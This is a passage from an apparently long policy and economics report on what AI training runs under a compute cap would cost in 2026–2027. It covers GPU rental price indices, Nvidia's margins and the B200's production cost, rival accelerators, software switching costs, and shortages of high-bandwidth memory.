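| First quarter of 2024 | $5.78 | $2.50–3.10 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $1.90–2.10 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $3.34 | $1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 |
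| April 2026 | no figure | $2.10–2.70 |

Buyers who needed chips at short notice paid most of the premium in the 2023 shortage. Over the next two years, the composite index more than halved and the midpoint of one-year contracts fell from about $3 to $1.70. Neoclouds then had spare chips and competed to rent them out before the next generation arrived. Most people in the market expected H100 rents to keep falling as Blackwell chips came into service. In theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange*, Carmen Li, who runs the price-data company Silicon Data, sums up the mood of 2025 as "the compute price will keep going down forever."

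The hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose 38%, to $2.35, between October 2025 and March 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the rise mainly to demand from image and video generation and from AI agents, which work through long tasks and use far more computing than a chat. The popularity of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on rented chips, added to demand. Supply also fell short. Some operators delayed or abandoned new clusters because memory prices had jumped and server makers had raised their prices by more than the extra cost. AI companies kept the H100s they already had by renewing old contracts, in some cases at the rate they had agreed two or three years before. By March, operators had sold all the capacity due to open before August or September.

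At baseline utilization, these changes raised the cost of a 10^24 FLOP run on H100s from about $1.2 million at the October low to about $1.7 million in March. The same run would have cost $4.6 million at the composite price of late 2023.

### What each index measures

In the table above, the composite index barely moved in early 2026, while prices for one-year contracts rose by more than a third. On-demand capacity, which customers rent by the hour with no commitment, had sold out by February. Providers tend to keep its posted price fixed for long periods, so when demand rises, capacity sells out before the price changes. An index that relies on posted prices can therefore miss the start of a shortage.

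| Index | Prices it uses | Strength or weakness for a late entrant |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis one-year | Monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers, checked against transactions | Covers the kind of contract a training team might sign |
| SemiAnalysis composite | Hourly average over clouds and marketplaces, with large clouds weighted more heavily; adds survey data for the H100 | Long history, but slow to react |
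| Silicon Data | Spot prices, 12- and 24-month contracts, and a forward curve | Shows how the price changes with the length of the contract |
| Ornn | Completed rental deals | Real transactions, but reacts sharply to scarcity |
| Platts | Daily assessments of US on-demand and interruptible rents | Too new to have a history |

Platts, the commodity-price service of S&P Global, joined the others on 1 December 2026. *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品* (吳, 2026) reports that Platts publishes 16 price assessments a day for the H100, H200, B200 and B300. Half are in dollars per GPU-hour and half in dollars per million output tokens, the units of text that a model produces. Platts already publishes price assessments for oil, gas and electricity, but cloud providers and traders have not yet adopted its GPU prices.

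Rental prices for the same chip can differ widely. In the spring of 2026, when the composite index put the B200 at $3.68 an hour, SemiAnalysis found customers competing to pay Amazon $14 an hour for one at short notice. In late November, Ornn put the price at about $9. Ornn's figure is higher than the index's partly because rents rose during the year, and partly because the index averages many kinds of offer while Ornn's figure reflects recent deals.

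### What renters pay for a unit of speed

Because the H100 and the B200 differ in speed, it is more useful to compare them for training by rent per unit of peak speed. The figures below use 16-bit peaks of 989 trillion operations per second for the H100 and H200, and 2,250 trillion for the Blackwell chips. The GB300 figure is approximate and based on the closely related B300.

| Chip, price source and date | Rent per hour | Rent per quadrillion operations per second | Run of 10^24 FLOP |
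|---|---|---|---|
| H100, SemiAnalysis one-year, October 2025 | $1.70 | $1.72 | $1.2 million |
| H100, SemiAnalysis composite, spring 2026 | $2.82 | $2.85 | $2.0 million |
| B200, SemiAnalysis composite, April 2026 | $3.68 | $1.64 | $1.1 million |
| GB300, Nishball one-year, July 2026 | $6.75 | $3.00 | $2.1 million |
| GB300, Nishball six-year, July 2026 | $4.00 | $1.78 | $1.2 million |
| H200, Ornn, 23 November 2026 | $6.53 | $6.60 | $4.6 million |
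| B200, Ornn, 23 November 2026 | $9.07 | $4.03 | $2.8 million |
| B300, Ornn, 23 November 2026 | $10.87 | $4.83 | $3.4 million |

The B200, a Blackwell chip, cost about 40% less per unit of speed than the previous generation's H100 in the spring and H200 in November. The November comparison slightly overstates the B200's advantage, because the H200 has the H100's processor with more memory, which is worth most to people running finished models. For 16-bit training, the newer Blackwell chip, the B300, cost about 20% more per unit of speed than the B200 in November.

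Renting training time became more expensive between 2025 and 2026. A one-year GB300 contract in July 2026 cost far more per unit of speed than a one-year H100 contract had in October 2025, even though the GB300 is a generation newer. Only customers who committed for six years paid about the same for each unit of speed as the earlier H100 renters. The gains from better chips went to the chips' owners and to renters with long contracts.

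In the worked example, a B200 costs its owner about $2.52 an hour at 7% interest. The November rent of $9.07 would leave more than $6 of profit, which gives a sense of how much of that rent came from scarcity. Few owners collect that much, since most of their chips are on long contracts at lower rates. But the gap makes buying more attractive relative to renting. IntuitionLabs estimates that buying an H100 and keeping it busy becomes cheaper than renting one after 18 to 24 months. With the assumptions above and no interest, a B200 would take about 26 months at the April rent and about 9 at the November rent. A state that expected to do several training runs, or to use the chips for running models afterward, would have had good reason to buy.

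### Signs of softening in November

Rents had started to fall by the end of the year. *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026) reports that Ornn's B200 price was 8.8% below its 8 November peak, the H200 16% below its 11 November peak, and the B300 24% below its mid-October peak. SpaceX, which rents out chips from its own data centers, cut its price for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, which is about what its largest customers pay.

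Some companies also had chips to spare. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, will not renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s. SpaceX has offered them to new tenants for early 2027 at around $5 an hour, 23% below Ornn's price. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes "a sudden overhang of supply". Brokers also told The Information that some AI startups were quietly trying to rent out their own servers (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*).

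SemiAnalysis recorded a 10% fall in B300 and GB300 contract prices in November, the first monthly fall in most of those series, but doesn't think demand has weakened. It argues that short-contract prices were badly distorted for most of 2026 because so few of these contracts were signed, and that new supply has restored a working market (华尔街见闻, *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？*, 2026). Nvidia's partners are adding more than 600 megawatts, enough for roughly 290,000 GB300s, mostly for contracts of one to three years. SpaceX is building 3 gigawatts, and a new US rule on remote access has freed about 300 megawatts that overseas customers had rented. Buyers can already reserve 20,000 GB300s from February 2027.

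Silicon Data also put the B200's spot rental price 28% higher in November than in May, according to 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. Prices can rise or fall in a single week. In the last full week of November, the implied rental price of one Blackwell chip, the B200, rose 4.7% while that of another, the B300, fell 5.7% (EconoTimes, *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*, 2026).

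Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, argues that the market has split, with rents still rising for large clusters with fast connections between the chips and falling only for clusters of about 5,000 GPUs or fewer that don't need such connections. Neither he nor SemiAnalysis is neutral, since Musk has chips to rent out and SemiAnalysis earns money from price data, brokering and advice to lenders. But if the split is real, the level of a cap affects which market a training run can use. To finish in about a month, a run of 10^24 FLOP needs about 440 B200s, a run of 10^25 about 4,400, and a run of 10^26 about 44,000. Only the two smaller runs are small enough for the cheaper market, and even they may not suit it, because training on many chips together requires fast connections.

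### A pause or a break in the trend

Traders seem to expect the shortage to ease, because prices have risen less for longer contracts. Silicon Data's B200 spot price rose 28% in six months, while its 12-month contracts rose 22% and its 24-month contracts 14%. The GB300 prices from Nishball and colleagues also suggest that traders expect rents to fall. If six years cost an average of $4.00 an hour and the first year alone costs $6.75, the other five average $3.45. Some of that discount rewards the customer for committing, so the expected fall in rents is probably smaller.

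Expectations of this kind have a poor record. Silicon Data sells a forward curve, which SiliconANGLE (2026) describes as the industry's "collective expectation" of future on-demand prices, but traders can all be wrong at once. Rents on one-year H100 contracts fell about 24% a year between late 2023 and October 2025. Extending that trend to March 2026 would have given $1.52 an hour, but the actual contract price was $2.35.

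Parekh cites a JPMorgan estimate that AI chip shipments will grow from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. Demand may be weaker than rents suggest. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, points out that the price of AI output has plunged as rents have risen, and that growth in business spending on AI has slowed sharply. Companies can't keep paying more for chips indefinitely while charging less for what the chips produce.

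More expensive borrowing has the opposite effect, because fewer loans now mean fewer clusters later. Parekh (2026), in an October issue of *AI*, reports that worldwide AI debt issuance fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September. If lenders keep lending less, some of the 2027 chips will go only to buyers who can pay in cash, and short contracts will stay scarce.

On balance, the 2026 rise looks more like a pause in the long fall in prices than the end of it. Rents rose far above what a B200 costs to own and run, which gives owners a strong reason to add capacity, and after the previous shortage the composite price halved in under two years. For the long fall to end, the cost of owning a chip would have to rise too, through more expensive hardware, shorter useful lives or permanently expensive credit. The pause was still long enough to upset a budget. For a late entrant in 2027,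 a range of $4 to $9 an hour for a Blackwell chip is more prudent than any single forecast. At those rents, a run of 10^24 FLOP would cost between $1.2 million and $2.8 million.

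## Chip sellers' margins and competition

In late 2025, Nvidia's B200 chip sold for about $40,000, several times what it cost to make. If competition reduced that margin, training a model up to the compute cap could get cheaper even if the hardware didn't improve.

### How margin sets the price

Gross margin is the share of the sale price left after the seller has paid to make the product. Research, other staff costs and taxes all come out of it. If the margin and the production cost are known, the price follows:

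price = production cost / (1 − margin)

A seller charges four times the production cost at a 75% margin and twice the production cost at a 50% margin. A fall in margin from 75% to 50% therefore halves the price if the production cost stays the same.

Nvidia reports that its margin across all its products was 74.8% in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, up from 73.4% a year earlier. On a slightly different accounting basis, it reports margins of 75.5% in fiscal 2025 and 71.3% in fiscal 2026. In its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Nvidia said it expected the margin to fall to a low of 71% to 72% in the quarter ending in January 2027, then settle at 72% to 73% over the following year. In November 2026, it repeated its forecast for the January quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

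That dip in Nvidia's margin will not make chips cheaper. Nvidia attributes it to the rising price of memory, and is raising its own prices to recover part of the cost. Suppose a chip costs $25 to make and sells for $100, a margin of 75%. If the price rises to $110 and the margin slips to 72.5%, the buyer pays 10% more and the production cost must have risen to about $30.

### What a B200 costs to make

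Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* breaks down the chip's production cost. The estimate dates from April 2026 and ranges from $5,700 to $7,300, according to gentic.news. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's processors, also does the packaging, which joins the processor dies and the memory into one unit.

| Part | Cost | Basis of the estimate |
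|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | $2,900 | 192 gigabytes at about $15 each |
| Packaging | $1,100 | Nvidia's share of TSMC's packaging revenue, divided by the number of Blackwell chips |
| Packaging failures | $1,000 | Dies and memory lost when a package fails its tests |
| Two processor dies | $900 | $17,000 per silicon wafer, with about 60% of dies working |
| Other parts | about $500 | The remainder: power delivery, circuit board, assembly and testing |

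A wafer has room for about 65 of the B200's processor dies. If 60% of them work, each good die costs about $440. Packaging failures cost more than the dies because each failure also destroys the memory. If 80% of packages pass, the effective cost of the dies and memory in a working B200 rises from $3,800 to $4,750. Epoch AI considers pass rates from 65% to 95% plausible, so packaging losses are one of the least certain parts of the estimate.

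Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs $6,400 to make, which implies a margin of 79% at a price of $30,000 and 84% at $40,000. Both are above Nvidia's overall margin, probably because Nvidia sells most Blackwell chips inside larger systems with lower margins. Memory has become more expensive since Epoch AI made its estimate, so a B200 probably costs more to make now.

### What Google and Amazon pay for their own chips

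Google and Amazon avoid Nvidia's margin by designing their own accelerators. Epoch AI finds that Google's TPU v6e delivers 5.9 times as much peak performance per dollar as an H100 priced at $26,000, and Amazon's Trainium2 delivers 4.4 times as much. Google therefore pays about $4,400, and Amazon about $5,900, for the peak performance of one H100.

An outside buyer can't expect savings on that scale, because those costs include margins for partners such as Broadcom, which helps Google make the TPU, but none for Google or Amazon. The H100's price includes Nvidia's full margin. At its production cost of $6,400, a B200 would deliver about nine times as much 16-bit performance per dollar as the $26,000 H100, more than either in-house chip does. Most of the in-house advantage therefore comes from avoiding Nvidia's margin rather than from a better design.

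The H100 is also an old chip to compare against. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's newer GB300 at 2.3 times the H100's performance per dollar, or about 1.4 times if the GB300 is rated on 16-bit speed. The table uses the 16-bit figure and shows how many times as much performance per dollar an outside buyer would get if Google or Amazon added its own margin.

| Margin added | TPU v6e against H100 | TPU v6e against GB300 | Trainium2 against H100 | Trainium2 against GB300 |
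|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.9 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| 25% | 4.4 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 75% | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

Google could charge a 50% margin and still offer about twice the GB300's performance per dollar, but at a margin like Nvidia's it would offer almost no discount. Even the lower rows somewhat overstate the in-house chips' advantage, because they cover only the accelerator. A buyer also needs servers and a network, which don't get cheaper when the chip does.

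Google appears to keep a good part of the saving when it rents out TPUs. In *Google Cloud CEO* (Haranas, 2026), Thomas Kurian, who runs Google's cloud business, says Google recovers the cost of its own chips in half the time it takes with GPUs. If Google passed the whole saving on to customers, the two payback times would be about equal.

Kurian has also advertised 2.7 times the price-performance in training, as 정 (2026) reports in *"TPU 사업, 경쟁사 2배"⋯구글클라우드, AI 칩 사업 키운다*. The article doesn't name the chip he compared the TPU with. It may have been an older TPU, so the figure is not evidence of a discount relative to Nvidia.

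### Which rival chips a late entrant can get

Until 2026, outside customers could only rent TPUs through Google's cloud. Google announced direct sales in June, along with a $5 billion agreement with the investment firm Blackstone to build a 500-megawatt computing center, according to 雷科技's *Google开卖TPU，大厂想要靠AI芯片生产“低价token”*. The first TPUs had reached customers' own data centers by the end of the month. In *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, says the company's first priority is "allocating what we need to compete at the frontier", and Google still keeps most of its TPUs to use or rent out.

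Sales have grown quickly since then. By October they were "a meaningful contributor" to Google's cloud revenue growth, as Haranas (2026) reports in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*. Google sells complete systems with storage, networking and software, which suits buyers without the staff to assemble a cluster. But its known customers are very large. Anthropic is one of the main buyers, and TPUs now run in Meta's data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*.

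A late entrant that needs a few hundred or a few thousand chips for a month is more likely to rent them. It may have more providers to choose from, since Google has reportedly been courting cloud companies that Nvidia backs (Chen, 2026, *Google reportedly ramps up TPU push to court Nvidia-backed cloud providers*).

Amazon makes Trainium for its own use and rents it out through its cloud. A customer pays Amazon's rental margin on top of the chip's cost, so the ratio of 4.4 doesn't indicate how much the customer pays. Buying from AMD is easier because it mainly sells its accelerators to outside customers. Its prices include its margin, so a buyer can compare them directly with Nvidia's. Epoch AI's published series combines AMD's chips with several other makers', so it doesn't show how large a discount AMD offers. Huawei and other Chinese companies also sell accelerators, mostly to buyers in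 China.

### The cost of leaving Nvidia's software

AI developers have built for years on CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its GPUs. Most write models in frameworks such as PyTorch, which can run on several makers' chips, but the fastest underlying routines are often written in CUDA, and engineers have to rewrite and tune them for a different chip. 雷科技 considers a hasty switch especially risky in training, where teams have the most experience with Nvidia's system. It points out that the Chinese developer DeepSeek could train on Huawei's chips only after working closely with Huawei over several versions.

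Nvidia argues that this gives it an advantage with the buyers who might become late entrants. In its August call, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that states, smaller cloud companies and ordinary businesses "don't buy custom chips" because they need someone to build the whole system for them. These customers provide about half of Nvidia's data-center revenue. Huang has an interest in saying so, and Google also offers complete systems. His argument about resale is stronger, because a buyer that has finished its run can rent Nvidia chips to almost anyone, while fewer customers can use a TPU or Trainium.

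Whether switching chips is worthwhile depends on the size of the training run. Suppose five engineers, who each cost $300,000 a year, need six months to move a team's software to a rival chip, for a total of $750,000. Suppose also that the rival chip costs 30% less to rent for the same peak speed.

| Cap | Cost on H100s at baseline | Saving from the rival chip | Saving after $750,000 of engineering |
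|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | $2.1 million | $0.6 million | −$0.1 million |
| 10^25 | $21 million | $6.3 million | $5.6 million |
| 10^26 | $211 million | $63 million | $63 million |

For a single run at the lowest cap, the team gains little by switching from Nvidia. At the higher caps, utilization matters far more than the engineering cost. If the team achieves only 28% utilization on the unfamiliar chip, instead of the baseline 40%, it loses the entire 30% discount. A team with no CUDA code gives up less by starting on a TPU, but it will find fewer experienced people to hire.

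### Will competition bring margins down?

Nvidia's margin leaves rivals a lot of room to undercut its prices. Some of its largest customers (Google, Amazon, Meta and Anthropic) can now use chips that Nvidia doesn't make, and OpenAI is designing its own. 정 reports that Morgan Stanley expects Google to sell $84 billion of TPUs directly in 2027 and $108 billion in 2028. If Google reached the 2027 figure, many large buyers would have a real alternative when they negotiated with Nvidia, though Google's TPU sales for the year would still be less than the $107.6 billion that Nvidia's data-center business took in during a single quarter of 2026.

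A rival with a cheaper chip design still has to secure the supplies to make it. Epoch AI tracks three inputs that Nvidia's accelerators and their main rivals all need: advanced TSMC wafers, TSMC's packaging, and high-bandwidth memory. It estimates that Nvidia has 63% to 70% of TSMC's capacity for the type of packaging these chips use. Nvidia has also raised its commitments to buy supplies to $390 billion (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). A rival that wants to double its output has to outbid Nvidia for these inputs or wait for new factories.

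While the shortage lasts, a rival that can already sell every chip it makes has little reason to cut prices. In August, Nvidia said its customers' forecast demand was enough to double its revenue in the year to January 2028, but that it had only enough supply to grow by about 70%. It expected supply to remain a bottleneck until at least then. In November it raised its forecast for that year, Shilov reports. Amazon has its own accelerator but has still agreed to install 2 million more Nvidia GPUs by mid-2028. If chip designers started competing on price before supply caught up, memory and packaging companies could raise their own prices and keep much of the saving.

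Evidence from 2026 favours the scarcity argument. Google began selling TPUs directly, yet Nvidia's margin was higher in October than a year earlier, and Nvidia is now raising prices. Competition will probably have more effect once manufacturers have spare capacity and need to win customers. Rents were already softening in November, so this could happen sooner than Nvidia expected in August, but a late entrant would be unwise to budget for it in 2027.

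### The effect on a capped run

A fall in the price of a chip reduces the price of a run by a smaller percentage, because the owner also pays for servers, electricity and a building. The next table varies only the chip's price in the earlier example of a B200 owner who borrows at 7%. The production cost stays at $6,400, and the multiplier compares each hourly cost with the cost at today's assumed chip price of $40,000.

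| Chip price | Nvidia's margin on the chip | Owner's cost per hour | Cost multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| $48,000 | 87% | $2.79 | 1.1 |
| $40,000 | 84% | $2.52 | 1.0 |
| $25,600 | 75% | $2.03 | 0.8 |
| $12,800 | 50% | $1.59 | 0.6 |
| $6,400 | 0% | $1.37 | 0.5 |

Huang's figures for a whole data center give a similar result. He estimates that a one-gigawatt site with Vera Rubin chips costs about $60 billion, of which Nvidia receives about $40 billion. At a 75% margin, about $30 billion of Nvidia's revenue is gross profit, which is half the cost of the site. If the margin fell to 50%, Nvidia would charge half as much and the site would cost about $40 billion, a third less.

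A reasonable range for the cost multiplier is 0.6 to 1.1. The low end requires Nvidia's margin on the chip to fall to 50%, or a rival to offer an equally good deal on a chip that the team can use just as well. The high end allows for a 20% rise in chip prices. For 2027, the safest assumption is a multiplier between 1.0 and 1.1. Renters would benefit from lower chip prices only if owners passed on the savings. Owners had little need to do so in November, when the B200's rent was more than three times the owner's cost. Applying the full range to the baseline gives a cost of $1.3 million to $2.3 million for a run of 10^24 FLOP, and about $127 million to $232 million for a run of 10^26.

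## High-bandwidth memory as a limit on cheap training

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) made up nearly half the cost of producing a B200 in early 2026, and its price will probably roughly double in 2027. Memory has also improved much more slowly than arithmetic, which could keep training expensive even as chips get faster.

### Why arithmetic has outrun memory

An accelerator's processor can hold only a little data, so it keeps the model's parameters and intermediate results on separate chips of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, and fetches them as needed. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is DRAM arranged for speed. The manufacturer stacks thin memory dies, often eight or twelve, on a base die and runs wires vertically through the stack. A very wide connection links the stack to the processor. Gaming cards use a cheaper kind of memory with a narrower connection. Nvidia's first data-center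 GPU with HBM, the P100 of 2016, had a memory bandwidth of 732 gigabytes a second, more than twice the best in the previous generation.

Even with HBM, memory has fallen behind. Del Sozzo and colleagues measured these growth rates for Nvidia's data-center GPUs from 2007 to 2025:

| Property | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth per year for each dollar of launch price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 62.3% | 1.43 years | 40.8% |
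| Memory size | 23.4% | 3.29 years | 9.0% |
| Memory bandwidth (data delivered per second) | 22.6% | 3.41 years | 7.8% |

At these rates, arithmetic speed grows about 130-fold in ten years and memory bandwidth about 8-fold. Designers could add arithmetic cheaply with tensor cores, which reuse each number many times after it reaches the chip. To raise bandwidth, they have to add memory stacks or faster wiring.

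The last column matters most for the price of training. If a run needed bandwidth in proportion to its arithmetic, its cost would eventually fall by only about 7% a year. Most of the work in training needs much less bandwidth than that.

### When a chip has to wait for memory

Slow memory holds a chip back only if the chip does little work on the data it fetches. Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. The roofline model uses it to calculate the highest speed a chip can reach on a given task:

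highest speed = the smaller of (peak speed) and (arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

An H100's memory delivers 3.35 trillion bytes per second, and the chip's peak speed is 989 trillion operations per second, or about 295 operations for each byte delivered. A task that performs at least that many operations per byte can run at the chip's full speed, while a task that performs fewer is limited by memory speed.

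A grid of 8,192 by 8,192 parameters in one layer of a model takes up 134 megabytes if each parameter is a 16-bit number. Applying the grid to one token of text takes 134 million operations, or one per byte. The H100 needs 40 microseconds to fetch the parameters and 0.14 microseconds to do the arithmetic, so it works at about 0.3% of its peak speed. With about 320 tokens at once, the chip does 320 times as much arithmetic on the same parameters and can reach its peak. With 8,192 tokens, it performs about 2,700 operations per byte, nine times as many as it needs to reach its peak.

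Training processes text in large batches, often millions of tokens, so the chip's arithmetic speed limits how fast it can do the large matrix multiplications. The smaller steps between them are still limited by memory bandwidth. To add two lists of 16-bit numbers, for example, the chip moves six bytes for each addition. Engineers combine such steps so that the data stays on the processor, but the remaining delays are one reason utilization is well below 100%.

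The threshold for full speed rose from about 26 operations per byte on the P100 to 295 on the H100. It then stopped rising, and is about 281 on the B300, because Nvidia raised bandwidth in step with 16-bit speed, which required much more HBM on each chip.

### How much memory a capped run needs

Memory also has to hold the model while it trains. With the common optimizer Adam (the method that decides how far to adjust each parameter), a standard 16-bit setup takes 16 bytes per parameter:

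| Item | Bytes per parameter |
|---|---|
| The parameter itself, in 16 bits | 2 |
| The gradient, which gives the direction of the next adjustment | 2 |
| A 32-bit copy, so that small adjustments don't disappear in rounding | 4 |
| Two running averages of past gradients | 8 |

A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs 1.12 terabytes, which would fill fourteen 80-gigabyte H100s. The 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored could hold such a model with 160 gigabytes to spare. A small hidden cluster would thus have enough memory to train it, but a run at the lowest cap would take about five years.

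Capped runs would suit somewhat larger models. According to a rule of thumb DeepMind published in 2022, a developer gets the most from a fixed number of operations by training on about 20 tokens per parameter. Each token takes about six operations per parameter, so at the best model size the cap is about 120 times the square of the parameter count.

| Cap (FLOP) | Parameters | Memory at 16 bytes each | H100s needed to hold it | H100s needed to finish in about 29 days |
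|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 91 billion | 1.5 terabytes | 19 | 1,000 |
| 10^25 | 289 billion | 4.6 terabytes | 58 | 10,000 |
| 10^26 | 913 billion | 14.6 terabytes | 183 | 100,000 |

A team that wants to finish in a month needs at least 50 times as many chips as it takes to hold the model. Many recent models need more memory than the rule suggests because they use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. It would need 10.7 terabytes of memory, or 135 H100s. Its developer would need far more chips than that to train it in a month.

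### Fitting a model into less memory

No single accelerator can hold a terabyte of parameters, gradients and optimizer data, so large runs split them among many chips, which is called sharding. Each chip has to collect a layer's parameters from the others just before it uses them. Full sharding moves about one and a half times as much data between chips as keeping a complete copy on each one would. This extra traffic lowers utilization when the connections between chips are slow.

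Training also requires memory for activations, the intermediate results used later to compute the gradients. In a typical 70-billion-parameter design, these take roughly 22 megabytes per token, so one 4,096-token passage takes about 90 gigabytes, more than an H100's memory. With recomputation, the chip stores only the input to each layer and recalculates the rest when needed. This cuts the 90 gigabytes to about 5 but adds about a third to the arithmetic.

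Inspectors would count every operation performed under the draft treaty, so full recomputation would use a quarter of a 10^24 FLOP allowance to repeat earlier calculations. If a cap counted only useful training operations, a team could do the full amount of training, but recomputation would make the run cost a third more. Teams usually recompute only the steps whose results take up a lot of memory but need little arithmetic, which adds far fewer operations.

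Lower precision also saves memory. Storing Adam's two running averages as 8-bit numbers reduces the total from 16 bytes per parameter to 10, so the 70-billion-parameter model fits on nine H100s. But the extra rounding can make training unstable, so the team has to spend time and computing power on tests.

### Why running models takes more memory

A trained model writes one token at a time and has to read its parameters again for each one. One reading can serve many users at once, but the model also has to keep data about every earlier token in each conversation.

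In a typical 70-billion-parameter design, a conversation of 100,000 tokens takes up about 33 gigabytes of memory. Eight H100s together have 640 gigabytes. The parameters take up 140 gigabytes, which leaves room for 15 such conversations. To generate the next token in all 15, the chips spend about 24 milliseconds reading memory and less than one millisecond on arithmetic.

Companies that run models will therefore pay for extra memory, and chip designers have supplied it. The B300 has 270 gigabytes, or 0.12 gigabytes for each trillion 16-bit operations per second, compared with 0.08 for the H100. A team that rents B300s for training pays for memory it may hardly use. SemiAnalysis found in the spring of 2026 that some large models ran best on the newest Nvidia systems, while H100s could still offer the best value for training.

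In reinforcement learning, now a part of training, the model writes many answers and learns from the ones that score well. Memory limits how fast it can write them, as it does when running a trained model. A capped run that includes a lot of this work will have lower utilization and a higher cost than the baseline estimate.

### Three makers and a shared supply of wafers

SK hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, and the American company Micron make the HBM that accelerators use. All three also make ordinary DRAM for servers, computers and phones, partly on the same production lines. The market research firm TrendForce says HBM needs three to four times as many silicon wafers as ordinary DRAM for the same amount of memory (Sean, 2026, *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*).

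TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) estimates how much of the industry's capacity HBM will take:

| End of year | HBM's share of DRAM wafers | HBM's share of DRAM capacity in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18% | 8% |
| 2026 | 22% | 9% |
| 2027 | 30% | 13% |

The 2027 shares imply that HBM uses about 2.9 times as many wafers per bit as ordinary memory, slightly below the range in Sean's report. Either way, a maker that moves a wafer to HBM removes more bits of ordinary memory from the market than it adds in HBM.

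A shortage of ordinary memory can also raise the price of HBM. HBM used to cost four to five times as much as server memory, according to TrendForce's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026* (2025). When Nvidia opened talks for 2026 supply in May 2025, buyers had more bargaining power and negotiated prices well below 2025 levels. Cloud companies then began stocking up on server memory, and suppliers used the resulting shortage to renegotiate their HBM contracts at higher prices.

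The price of ordinary memory rose much faster than that of HBM, because makers usually set HBM prices only once a year. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis found that contract prices for one common type of ordinary memory were heading toward five times their level a year earlier. By the first quarter, a wafer of server memory brought in more revenue than a wafer of HBM. In June, South Korean media reported that SK hynix was slowing its conversion of production lines to HBM4, the newest generation, in favour of ordinary DRAM (Chiang, 2026, *DRAM price surge tests South Korean memory makers' HBM4 push*). Chip designers therefore had to offer more for HBM or risk losing supply.

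### Prices and contracts for 2027

TrendForce expects the average price of HBM to rise from $1.67 per gigabit in 2026 to $3.70 in 2027, or from about $13 to $30 per gigabyte. It puts HBM4 at $3 to $5.50 per gigabit. Samsung reportedly asked for a price in the mid-to-upper $4 range, compared with about $1.50 for its previous generation. However, *Samsung’s HBM prices tipped to more than double in 2027* (Moon, 2026) cautions that these are not final contract prices.

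A large rise in HBM prices for 2027 is close to certain, though its exact size is unclear. In September, Micron told investors that it had signed contracts for most of its 2027 HBM at sharply higher prices (鲍, 2026, *美光电话会*). SK hynix has also finished its 2027 price talks.

Memory suppliers have been selling out further and further ahead. In October 2025, SK hynix said its memory was "virtually sold out" for 2026 (The Korea Times, 2025, *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand*). By August 2026, all three makers had allocated their 2027 DRAM and HBM, and buyers were typically getting 60% to 70% of what they wanted, according to 鲍 (2026, *报道：存储三大原厂“2027年产能已提前售罄”，应验“明年是存储最短缺年份”*). That October, SK hynix said it had effectively sold everything through 2029, counting orders still under negotiation, and that requests for HBM were more than twice what it could supply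 (권 and 박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*).

Sellers have an interest in predicting a long shortage, and their forecasts have changed. In 2025, SK hynix expected HBM supply to stay tight through 2027, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix* (2025). The company now expects the wider memory shortage to last through 2030. Buyers' financial commitments are better evidence. Micron's long-term customers have pledged $32 billion, mostly as cash deposits, under contracts that oblige them to pay even if they don't take the memory.

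A late entrant normally gets HBM inside an accelerator rather than buying it separately. TrendForce expects Nvidia to account for 42% of HBM demand in 2027 and Google for 31%. A state that designed its own chip to avoid their prices would have to compete with them for HBM. Export controls on HBM would make this even harder for some states.

### New factories and smaller stacks

The makers are adding capacity, but little of it will be ready before 2027.

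| Project | Planned date |
|---|---|
| SK hynix's M15X plant reaches full capacity | End of 2026 |
| SK hynix opens the first cleanroom at its Yongin site | Early 2027 |
| SK hynix's stacking capacity grows from 200,000 to 260,000 wafers a month | End of 2027 |
| Samsung's stacking capacity grows from 180,000 to 280,000 wafers a month | End of 2027 |
| Micron's new factories ease its shortage | 2028 or later |

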